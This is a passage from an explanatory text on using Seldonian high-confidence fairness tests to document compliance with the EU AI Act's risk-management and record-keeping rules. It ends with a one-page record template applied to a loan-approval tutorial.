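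A behavioral constraint fits this wording well, because the user defines the metric, *g*, and fixes ε and δ before the test. But Article 9 does not require a high-confidence bound or specify values for the thresholds. A provider could plausibly argue that it meets a predefined threshold of 10% if the observed error rate on a test set is below 10%, even though the true rate might well be higher.

The requirements are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring and hiring. It postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as lifts.

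A provider could use a Seldonian test to document which harm it measured, what limit it set beforehand, and how likely its procedure was to pass a model that exceeds the limit. Annex IV of the Act also requires test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. If the logs are complete, an inspector can see how many attempts came before the one that passed.

The test could not prove that the system is lawful. A lender's model might satisfy equal opportunity for men and women but discriminate against older people, or break a rule unrelated to error rates. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. A bound can estimate that risk, but people still have to decide whether to accept it. Because conditions change, a certificate issued at release cannot replace the monitoring that the Act requires afterwards.

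### A one-page record

A team could fill in the record below for each model and have a named person sign and date it. The last column shows how much of the record a reader could complete from the loan tutorial.

| Item | What to record | Loan tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the model decides, and for whom | Loan approval, for a bank's applicants |
| Choice of *g* | Who chose it, which affected people they asked, and who disagreed | The toolkit's developers, as an example |
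| Meaning of *g* | The formula, the same thing in plain words, and what a "positive" prediction means | Ratio of average predicted risks for men and women; positive means high risk |
| ε | The limit, who set it and why | Ratio of at least 0.9; no reason given |
| δ | The value, who set it, and whether it covers one constraint or all of them | 0.05, for one constraint |
| Data | Source, dates, number of people in each group, and how the team knows who belongs to which | 1,000 records from the 1970s; the sex labels are wrong |
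| Split | Records used for choosing and for testing, and how the team kept them apart | 400 and 600, split by the Engine |
| Bound | Method, assumptions and software version | Student's t, which assumes a roughly normal average; version not given |
| Attempts | Every run on these data, including those that ended in NSF | One shown; earlier attempts unknown |
| Result | The upper bound on *g*, not just "passed" | "Passed" |
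| If NSF | What stays in use, and whether it meets the limit | Not given |
| End of the guarantee | An expiry date, the changes that would end it sooner, and who checks for them | Not given |
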